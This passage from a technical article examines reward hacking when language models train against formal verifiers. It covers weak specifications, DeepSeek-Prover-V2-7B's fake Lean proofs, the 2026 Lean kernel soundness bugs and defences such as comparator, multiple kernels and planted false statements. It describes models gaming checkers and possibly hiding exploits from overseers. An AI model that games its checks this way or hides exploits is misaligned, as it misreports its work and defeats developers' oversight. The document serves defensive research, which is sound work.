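The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was a specification that left out part of the required behaviour. It typically described some functions correctly and left others unconstrained. Only about 4% of the specifications were so weak that a buggy version of a function they covered could pass verification. Opus 4.8 was not training on these tasks, so these were ordinary mistakes. Training with acceptance as the reward would reinforce the mistakes that make verification easier.

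Writing its own specification and verifying against it did not help the model fix the issues either. Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without a specification and between 83.8% and 85.6% with its own, depending on the verification tool. With a correct specification from the benchmark, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%. About 3 of the roughly 10 extra percentage points came from learning which functions to change.

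*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested AI agents on writing specifications for competitive programming problems. Some of their specifications could let wrong programs verify, and others rejected valid answers. Correct specifications were rarer on harder problems.

The same gap can appear when AI writes the formal statement of a theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers settles a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

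Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the theorem false, and then no proof would exist. But a theorem made trivial by an error would still have a proof.

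### Detecting the problem

Some loopholes can be found before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many unusual or wrong outputs to see whether it accepts any. For Lean, the nine patterns from the LongCat team are a good starting set, and the reward function should reject an example of each.

A sudden jump in the pass rate is the easiest sign of hacking to notice during training. Real progress can also be fast, so a jump is only a reason to inspect the outputs. A jump is more suspicious if it is equally large on easy and hard problems, because most tricks work on both. Another sign is that outputs become short and repetitive, which the Dafny thesis reports from its first training run. Hacking can also develop without an obvious jump, as in the experiment by Helff and colleagues, where the rewarded score continued to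 rise.

Another test is to run a stricter checker on a sample of accepted outputs, without letting its results affect the reward. If 5% of accepted outputs are fake and the stricter checker catches them all, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one fake. The stricter checker can be slow, since it runs only on a sample. For Lean, Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest a program called comparator, which allows only a short list of axioms and forbids tactics that require trusting more than the kernel.

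They also recommend making the reward as strict as possible. This is sensible, but the model trains against any check in the reward, so passing that check is no longer independent evidence. At least one test should therefore stay outside the reward. Moya and colleagues support this with a proof that even a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Independent checks of some outputs provide the missing information. Moya and colleagues use these checks to correct the training updates, which reduced hacking and increased correctness in simple simulated problems.

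Another independent test is to plant false statements among the training problems and record every accepted "proof" of one. Each one is a false accept, so nobody has to read the output to check. False statements are easy to make by removing a hypothesis from a theorem and keeping the result only if it can be disproved in Lean. If the model cheats on 2% of its attempts, 100 attempts at false statements have an 87% chance of exposing it.

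Planted false statements should look like the other problems, because otherwise the model might cheat only on those. A proof of a planted statement should earn no reward, even if the reward function accepts it. If the model may submit disproofs, a valid disproof can still earn the normal reward, so few attempts are wasted.

The same idea works for other certificates. A task can require a two-colouring of a triangle, or integers r and s certifying that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 9. A train puzzle can include two trains that differ only in their names, with one labelled eastbound and the other westbound. No general rule can tell them apart, so any output that passes must rely on the names.

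For specifications, the equivalent is a program known to be wrong. Ma, Mikek and colleagues require that the code from before the bug fix fail to verify against the new specification, and that most versions with one small change fail too. For the list search, good tests would be a program that always returns 0 and one that always returns the list's length. A program can also fail to verify because its proof is incomplete, so it is safer to check directly that the specification rejects a wrong result, such as 0 for a search for 7 in the list 5, 7.

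These planted problems mainly catch tricks that work on almost any problem, but they don't catch a model that exploits a weak or leaky specification on one particular task. Finding those cases requires reading accepted outputs. The Dafny thesis found both the weak specifications and the leaked answers by reading logged outputs for five problems. The most useful outputs to read are unusually short ones, those for the hardest problems, and those the stricter checker rejects.

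### Repairing the reward and the model

A repair should close the whole class of loophole, because a list of forbidden commands will miss new tricks. It is safer for the environment to supply the statement and all its definitions, let the model add only helper lemmas and proofs, and reject everything else. This may reject some valid proofs, such as those that need a new definition. The environment could then allow new definitions that don't change the meaning of anything in the original problem.

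Faulty problems have to be removed. The stricter task set in the Dafny thesis contains only the 1,149 of 2,334 tasks that passed a filter for difficulty, faithfulness to the description and leaked answers.

If a detected fake earns a reward of 0, the same as an honest failure, GRPO discourages cheating only in groups where another attempt passes. On problems the model can't solve, every attempt earns 0, so GRPO doesn't discourage the fakes. This might partly explain the 203 outputs that failed the structural check after the LongCat repair. Penalizing detected fakes solves this problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are fakes with a reward of −1 and the others are honest failures with 0, the fakes get an advantage of −1.73 and the honest failures +0.58. Ma and colleagues' reward includes such a penalty. The check has to be accurate, though, because penalizing valid proofs teaches the model to avoid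 them.

Finally, training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the jump. A model that exploits the checker most of the time produces few valid attempts to reinforce, so a repaired reward may take a long time to correct it. Measuring each saved checkpoint's hack rate with the new checker is more reliable than judging by eye where the jump began. Resuming from an earlier checkpoint discards more training, but the model has learned fewer exploits by that point.

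Fake proofs also have to be removed from any stored data, or expert iteration will train on them again. The pass rates recorded after the checkpoint are wrong too, and a rule that drops problems after two perfect rounds may have removed hard problems that the model never solved.

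## Errors inside the checker

Even when the environment protects the statement and sends the complete proof to the kernel, the checker can return a wrong verdict. The harm depends mostly on whether the model can get the same wrong verdict again. Random errors, which the model can't learn to cause, mostly slow training. A repeatable error depends on some feature of the output, and a model that is rewarded once for that feature will produce it more often.

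### Random errors

Let a be the probability that the checker accepts an invalid output, and f the probability that it rejects a valid one. With a binary reward, a valid output earns 1 − f on average and an invalid one earns a. The gap between them is

J = (1 − f) − a = 1 − a − f.

If a checker accepts invalid outputs at rate a = 0.05 and rejects valid ones at rate f = 0.10, valid outputs earn 0.90 on average and invalid ones earn 0.05. The gap, J = 1 − a − f, is 0.85 instead of the 1 that an error-free checker would give. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the model learns only from this gap. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average update points in the right direction but is 85% as large as it would be with an error-free checker. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information about validity, and below 0 the model learns to prefer invalid outputs.

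Gupta and Joshi organise much of their October 2026 review around J. In one study they cite, a rule-based checker for mathematics answers had a false-reject rate of 10.4% and no false accepts, so J was about 0.90. A language model judging the same problems had a false-accept rate of 33.6% and a false-reject rate of 16.2%, so J was about 0.50.

J describes only the average update, which can be very noisy when valid outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are valid, with a = 0.05 and f = 0.10 as before. The checker accepts 90 valid outputs and 495 invalid ones, so only 15% of the accepted outputs are valid. Expert iteration would still move the model in the right direction, since the share of valid outputs rises from 1% to 15%, but most of its training examples would be invalid. This may be why false accepts did more damage than false rejects in a code-generation experiment that compared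 them at J = 0.3. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false accepts, 16.0 when most were false rejects, and 20.8 with no errors.

J is also a poor guide to how much noise a particular model tolerates. Of the two models mentioned earlier that trained with reversed rewards, one did well with 40% reversed (J = 0.2), while the other collapsed with 30% reversed (J = 0.4), although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level. In another study, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used models from the Qwen family, and most of the checkers were answer checkers, software tests or language-model judges.

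A proof kernel normally gives the same verdict every time it checks the same proof, so its errors are repeatable, apart from those caused by timeouts and hardware faults.

### How a repeatable error spreads

A simplified version of expert iteration shows how quickly a model can adopt an exploit. In each round, the model learns to use each method as often as it appears in that round's accepted outputs. Suppose that honest attempts pass 20% of the time and the exploit always passes. If a share e of the attempts use the exploit, the accepted outputs contain exploits and honest proofs in the ratio

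e : 0.2(1 − e).

The odds of the exploit, e/(1 − e), therefore grow fivefold each round. If they start at one in a million, they reach 5⁸/10⁶ ≈ 0.39 after eight rounds and 5⁹/10⁶ ≈ 1.95 after nine, by which point the exploit is more common than honest attempts.

| Rounds completed | Exploit's share of attempts | Exploit's share of accepted outputs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 20% |
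| 3 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 20% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 7% | 21% |
| 7 | 7% | 28% | 26% |
| 8 | 28% | 66% | 42% |
| 9 | 66% | 91% | 73% |
| 10 | 91% | 98% | 93% |

The pass rate barely changes for six rounds and then jumps, so a developer who watches only the pass rate will notice late.

The growth factor is the exploit's pass rate divided by the honest pass rate. The exploit takes about twenty rounds to become as common as honest attempts if those pass half the time, but only three if they pass 1% of the time. An exploit that passes less often than honest attempts becomes rarer, which may explain why the model in an experiment mentioned earlier ignored a trigger that worked only half the time.

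An honest proof of a false statement never passes the checker, so only the exploit earns a reward on false statements. If half the problems are false, the average honest pass rate falls from 20% to 10%, and use of the exploit grows tenfold per round. Accepting disproofs slows this growth, and planting false statements among the problems can reveal the exploit.

The calculation treats the exploit's share as a smooth quantity, but a model can't learn from an exploit it never samples. With 100,000 attempts per round, an exploit with a probability of one in a million turns up in about one round in ten. When it does, it is one of about 20,000 accepted outputs, or 50 times its original share. It then takes six or seven more rounds to become as common as valid certificates.

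The exploit can also start with a much larger share if the training data contain it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers first trained six models on another model's outputs, 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the six models began using it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the calculation above, an exploit that starts at 1.2% draws level in about three rounds. Published exploits could have a similar effect if they enter a model's training data.

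### DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and the unfinished proofs

The best-documented case of a theorem-proving model using a flaw in Lean involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The flaw, in Lean 4.9.0 and other versions before 4.20, was outside the kernel, in the code that processes the source text. It involved the lemma-search tactic mentioned earlier, which makes suggestions to someone still writing a proof. The tactic leaves the proof unfinished, and Lean normally fills the gap with a placeholder and prints a warning. Under certain conditions the warning did not appear, so a program that looked only for errors and warnings would treat the proof as complete.

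Ammanamanchi and colleagues identified three affected proofs, one for a miniF2F problem and two for PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek had presented all three as valid.

The evidence that the model learned this during reinforcement learning is indirect. *LeanTree* (2025) notes that the 7-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on some problems involving cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets), and suggests that only the smaller model had learned to use the flaw. This fits the calculation above, since a method that passes more often than honest proofs should become more common once the model has sampled it. But nobody outside DeepSeek has published how often the model used the tactic at different points in training.

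The model didn't need to look for a bug. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion on Lean's Zulip forum, GasStationManager (2025) examined the miniF2F solution and found that the unfinished step was a failed attempt to prove a true inequality. A reward function that accepts such attempts will reinforce them just as it reinforces valid proofs.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026), Vamshi and Yang measured how much the flaw can inflate results. Their tree search splits a theorem into smaller steps and uses Lean's acceptance of candidate proofs as part of its reward. The reward guided the search but did not train the models, which stayed fixed. After the experiments, they had Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed the proofs that depended on the placeholder. The table shows how many of 659 PutnamBench problems DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appeared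 to solve before and after this audit.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate complete proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Separate complete proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were fake. With separate proofs, raising the number of attempts from 32 to 128 added five apparent solutions but only one real one. The search reward counted the fakes as successes, so it may have steered the search towards them, though Vamshi and Yang don't draw that conclusion. Each row comes from a single run, so chance could explain some of the differences.

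The audit found no such proofs by the other two models it tested, and none by DeepSeek's model on miniF2F or on two sets of physics problems. It used Lean 4.15, so the flaw was still inflating results several versions after it was first reported.

Vamshi and Yang describe their audit of the axioms a proof depends on as "kernel-level", but it relies on Lean's command for listing axioms. Rute warned in 2025 that this command is part of the user interface and may have bugs. A proof that exploits a kernel bug could also pass the audit, since it need not depend on the `sorry` placeholder or any unusual axiom.

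### Bugs in the Lean kernel

Several such bugs came to light in 2026. An attacker needs a metaprogram to exploit the two that Lean's developers fixed in July. A metaprogram is a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file. Metaprograms usually define new tactics or notation, but they can also send a definition straight to the kernel, skipping the checks Lean applies to ordinary source text.

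Patrick Hulin found one of the July bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug let a metaprogram make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if both ran in the same process. Such a metaprogram could already get bad proofs accepted in simpler ways.

The other July bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

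The bug concerned nested types. A type in Lean lists the ways to build its members, and a nested type uses itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds a helper type to handle such a definition. If a parameter played no role in the stored data, it disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of anything. De Moura stresses that this was a programming error and that the underlying logic is sound.

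The Collatz file also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the place that the official kernel skipped, but the version used was about a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a data structure, that version didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The file put such an expression in the place that the official kernel skipped, so both kernels accepted the file.

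Someone had reported the nanoda bug and Bailey had fixed it shortly before the Collatz file appeared. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs surfaced then because models had become able to find them.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction through kernel bugs. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe the fixes. The table compares these bugs with the July ones. Lean4lean is a kernel written in Lean itself, and comparator, the strict checker mentioned earlier, rechecks finished proofs in a separate process.

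| Error | Fixed in 2026 | Accepted a false proof | Unaffected or caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined variables allowed in some definitions | July 22 | Official kernel, when sharing a process with the metaprogram | Comparator |
| Unchecked parameter in nested types (Collatz) | July 28 | Official kernel, comparator, lean4lean | Up-to-date nanoda |
| Result of an equality test depends on earlier tests | August 21 | Official kernel | Nanoda |
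| Faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | August 21 | Official kernel, nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| Memory corruption when a counter overflows | August 21 | Official kernel, with at least 18 GB of free memory | Nanoda |

None of these five bugs is known to have come from a training run. Hulin's was found in a search with an AI model, and the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) treat the Collatz file as a demonstration by Kumar, whom they credit with discovering the bug. The notes on *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) attribute the other three to adversarial testing with AI and say they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source, because ordinary source code doesn't trigger them. A model in training counts as an untrusted source here. The bugs show that AI can find exploits when asked to, but not how often a model would find one by accident while trying to prove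 theorems.

### Rechecking the finished proof

Comparator defends against everything that a metaprogram can do before the kernel sees the proof. It takes a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, it then works in five steps:

1. Build both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer.
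2. Export the results to plain data files.
3. Compare the two statements.
4. Check that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Run the exported proof through the kernel.

The exported data contain no programs to run, so a metaprogram can't interfere with the final check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator does not address the flaw behind DeepSeek's false proofs. But since comparator requires the named theorem and checks its axioms, it should reject those proofs.

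Comparator can't catch a kernel bug that survives the export, because its last step normally uses the official kernel. The Collatz bug was of this kind. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list one other bug that affected comparator and three confirmed soundness bugs that didn't. Users can add nanoda as another check, and the online version of comparator has run it by default since the Collatz episode.

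Strict rules about axioms also cause some false rejects. GasStationManager found that 11 of the miniF2F solutions published for another model, Kimina-Prover, used a tactic that trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Comparator forbids that tactic because compiler bugs have led to proofs of contradictions. In the case GasStationManager looked at closely, the tactic only counted the members of a small set. If the reward function uses comparator, the model will have to learn to prove such facts another way.

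After the Collatz episode, some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura disagrees, because an attacker could write the compiled files directly or change the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject invalid definitions however they arrive.

### Several kernels

An independent kernel catches errors in the official kernel unless its own authors made the same ones. According to a set of slides from Lean (2026), a disagreement between two kernels can also expose a bug that neither would reveal alone. De Moura regards the Collatz file as evidence for this approach because it relied on a different bug in each of two programs. Soon afterwards, an OpenAI cybersecurity model found programming mistakes in the official kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them.

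Multiplying the two kernels' error rates would be wrong, though. If each kernel wrongly accepted one random proof in a million, and the errors were independent, both would wrongly accept only one in a trillion. But Kumar's file was not a random proof, and once it reached a place that the official kernel didn't check, only nanoda's bug mattered.

It is better to include a second kernel in the reward from the start of training, and to keep both kernels up to date. If both must accept from the start, an output that exploits a bug in only one gets no reward, so the model has to sample both exploits together before training can reinforce them. If developers add the second kernel only after the model has learned to exploit the first, the model needs to find just one more exploit.

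Kernels can also share a mistake. Nanoda had the same faulty test for propositions as the official kernel, and lean4lean had the Collatz bug because it adapted its handling of these types from the official code. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, which discusses his testing site for kernels, Breitner (2026) notes that independent kernels have no clear specification to follow, so their developers have little to go on apart from the official kernel's behaviour.

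That site, the Lean Kernel Arena, tests whether kernels accept valid proofs and reject invalid ones. In February 2026 it had five kernels. By late November it had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, and 97 invalid proofs. Nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel rejected all 97.

Passing these tests is limited evidence that a kernel has no undiscovered bugs, because many of the tests come from bugs that people had already found and fixed. The tests also start from exported proofs, so they can't detect errors in the code that exports a proof or compares statements.

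The Arena's timings show that a second kernel need not slow training much. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of computing time to check mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Nanoda took 16 minutes, and the fastest kernel took about one minute. The time per proof in a training run will depend on how much of the library the program has to reload and recheck, but these timings suggest that the kernel is unlikely to be the bottleneck.

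### Verified checkers and small checkers

A more ambitious defence is to prove that the checker is correct. Lean4lean includes a formal description of Lean's logic and an unfinished proof that the kernel implements it. The proof does not yet cover the types involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura expects that extending the proof to those types would have revealed the error, because the proof would have failed there.

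Even a complete proof that the kernel's algorithm is correct would not cover bugs in the software the kernel runs on. The August memory bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for Lean programs. Lean's developers also stopped supporting older versions of a widely used arithmetic library because bugs in them could make Lean accept false results. An independent kernel that doesn't use the same runtime or library would be unaffected by these bugs.

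Breitner's lean-inductive-models takes a less ambitious approach, translating complicated type definitions into simpler ones and checking the result. A mistake in handling the complicated types is therefore less likely to go undetected. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the equality bug.

Checkers for simple certificates are much easier to trust. Researchers have used formal tools to verify checkers from the LEDA library. A checker for the greatest common divisor needs only a few lines, and a program can compare its output with the correct result on every combination of small inputs within minutes. If a, b and the claimed answer each range from 1 to 20, and the coefficients r and s from −20 to 20, there are about 13 million combinations.

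Even this exhaustive test on small inputs misses errors that appear only when numbers are large. In the earlier example of the eight-bit checker, the false certificate used r = 239, which is far outside the tested range. The test should therefore be combined with a proof that the arithmetic can't overflow, or the checker should use integers of unlimited size. For problems that have simple certificates, this gives much stronger assurance than is available for the whole of Lean, but most theorems have no such certificate.

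### Would anyone notice an exploit in training?

The 2025 GasStationManager discussion began with the argument that reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to break the checker and gives its developers no warning when it does. If the checker has a flaw, enough exploration will find it, and after each repair the search for another flaw begins. GasStationManager therefore wanted training systems designed on the assumption that the checker has bugs. Suggestions included planting false statements and having a second language model read accepted proofs and flag suspicious ones.

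When GasStationManager tried the second idea on DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both identified the unfinished step. They also rejected a valid proof that used unusual chains of tactics. The test was small and the models are now old, but the results suggest such a reader is better for choosing proofs to inspect than for setting the reward.

Rute replied that a short, heavily inspected checker could make the risk very small, and doubted that there would always be more bugs. He blamed the DeepSeek case on too much trust in the parts of Lean outside the kernel. He proposed using a fast checker in the training loop, running a stricter one periodically to look for bugs, and requiring the stricter one for all final results. GasStationManager agreed that better checkers were necessary but worried about tasks that also require trust in the compiler, and about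 much more capable models. Rute called these worries fair.

The kernel bugs of 2026 support GasStationManager's view that bugs would keep appearing. Rute had made an exception for "a true bug in the actual kernel", but thought only a really ingenious exploit would find one. Within about fourteen months, AI systems were helping people find several.

The growth calculation also supports auditing accepted outputs with a stricter checker kept outside the reward. After six rounds, when the pass rate has barely changed, a sample of 60 accepted outputs has a 99% chance of including at least one that uses the exploit. Developers would then have time to repair the reward before the exploit becomes widespread.

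If several fast kernels are available, two can decide the reward and a third can audit a sample without affecting it, so the audit need not make the reward less strict. Any fault the audit finds should be repaired, because an occasional correct reward is not enough to stop an established exploit. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers alternated a faulty checker with a correct one. They had to use the correct one every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the exploit.

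In 2026, after the Collatz episode, two people who work with formal methods publicly bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof would fool experts within a year. The bet concerns a later stage, when people read the finished proof. To count, the proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it and take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

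The formal-methods researcher betting that this will happen argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that Lean is attractive for training because it gives a reward automatically. A model trained to get past both Lean and other monitoring could also become good at fooling people. The researcher adds that some of the bugs OpenAI reported might have surfaced as reward hacking during training. Lean's release notes suggest deliberate testing instead, but they don't describe how OpenAI's models found each bug.

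The person betting against it writes Lean metaprograms professionally and also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating. The two bettors disagree about how easily a model can hide an exploit. A metaprogram that attacks Lean has to use a few distinctive commands, and the exported proof is inert data that experts can inspect with many different tools. For example, the false definition in the Collatz file causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source. The metaprogrammer worries most that a model could bury a small exploit in millions of lines of code.

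That argument is convincing for a famous conjecture, where experts have strong reasons to examine the proof, but it is much weaker for training. Dong and Ma's model wrote 241 million proofs, and no expert will read more than a tiny fraction of them. An exploit that a Lean programmer would recognise in an hour could earn rewards for an entire run unless another program rejects it.
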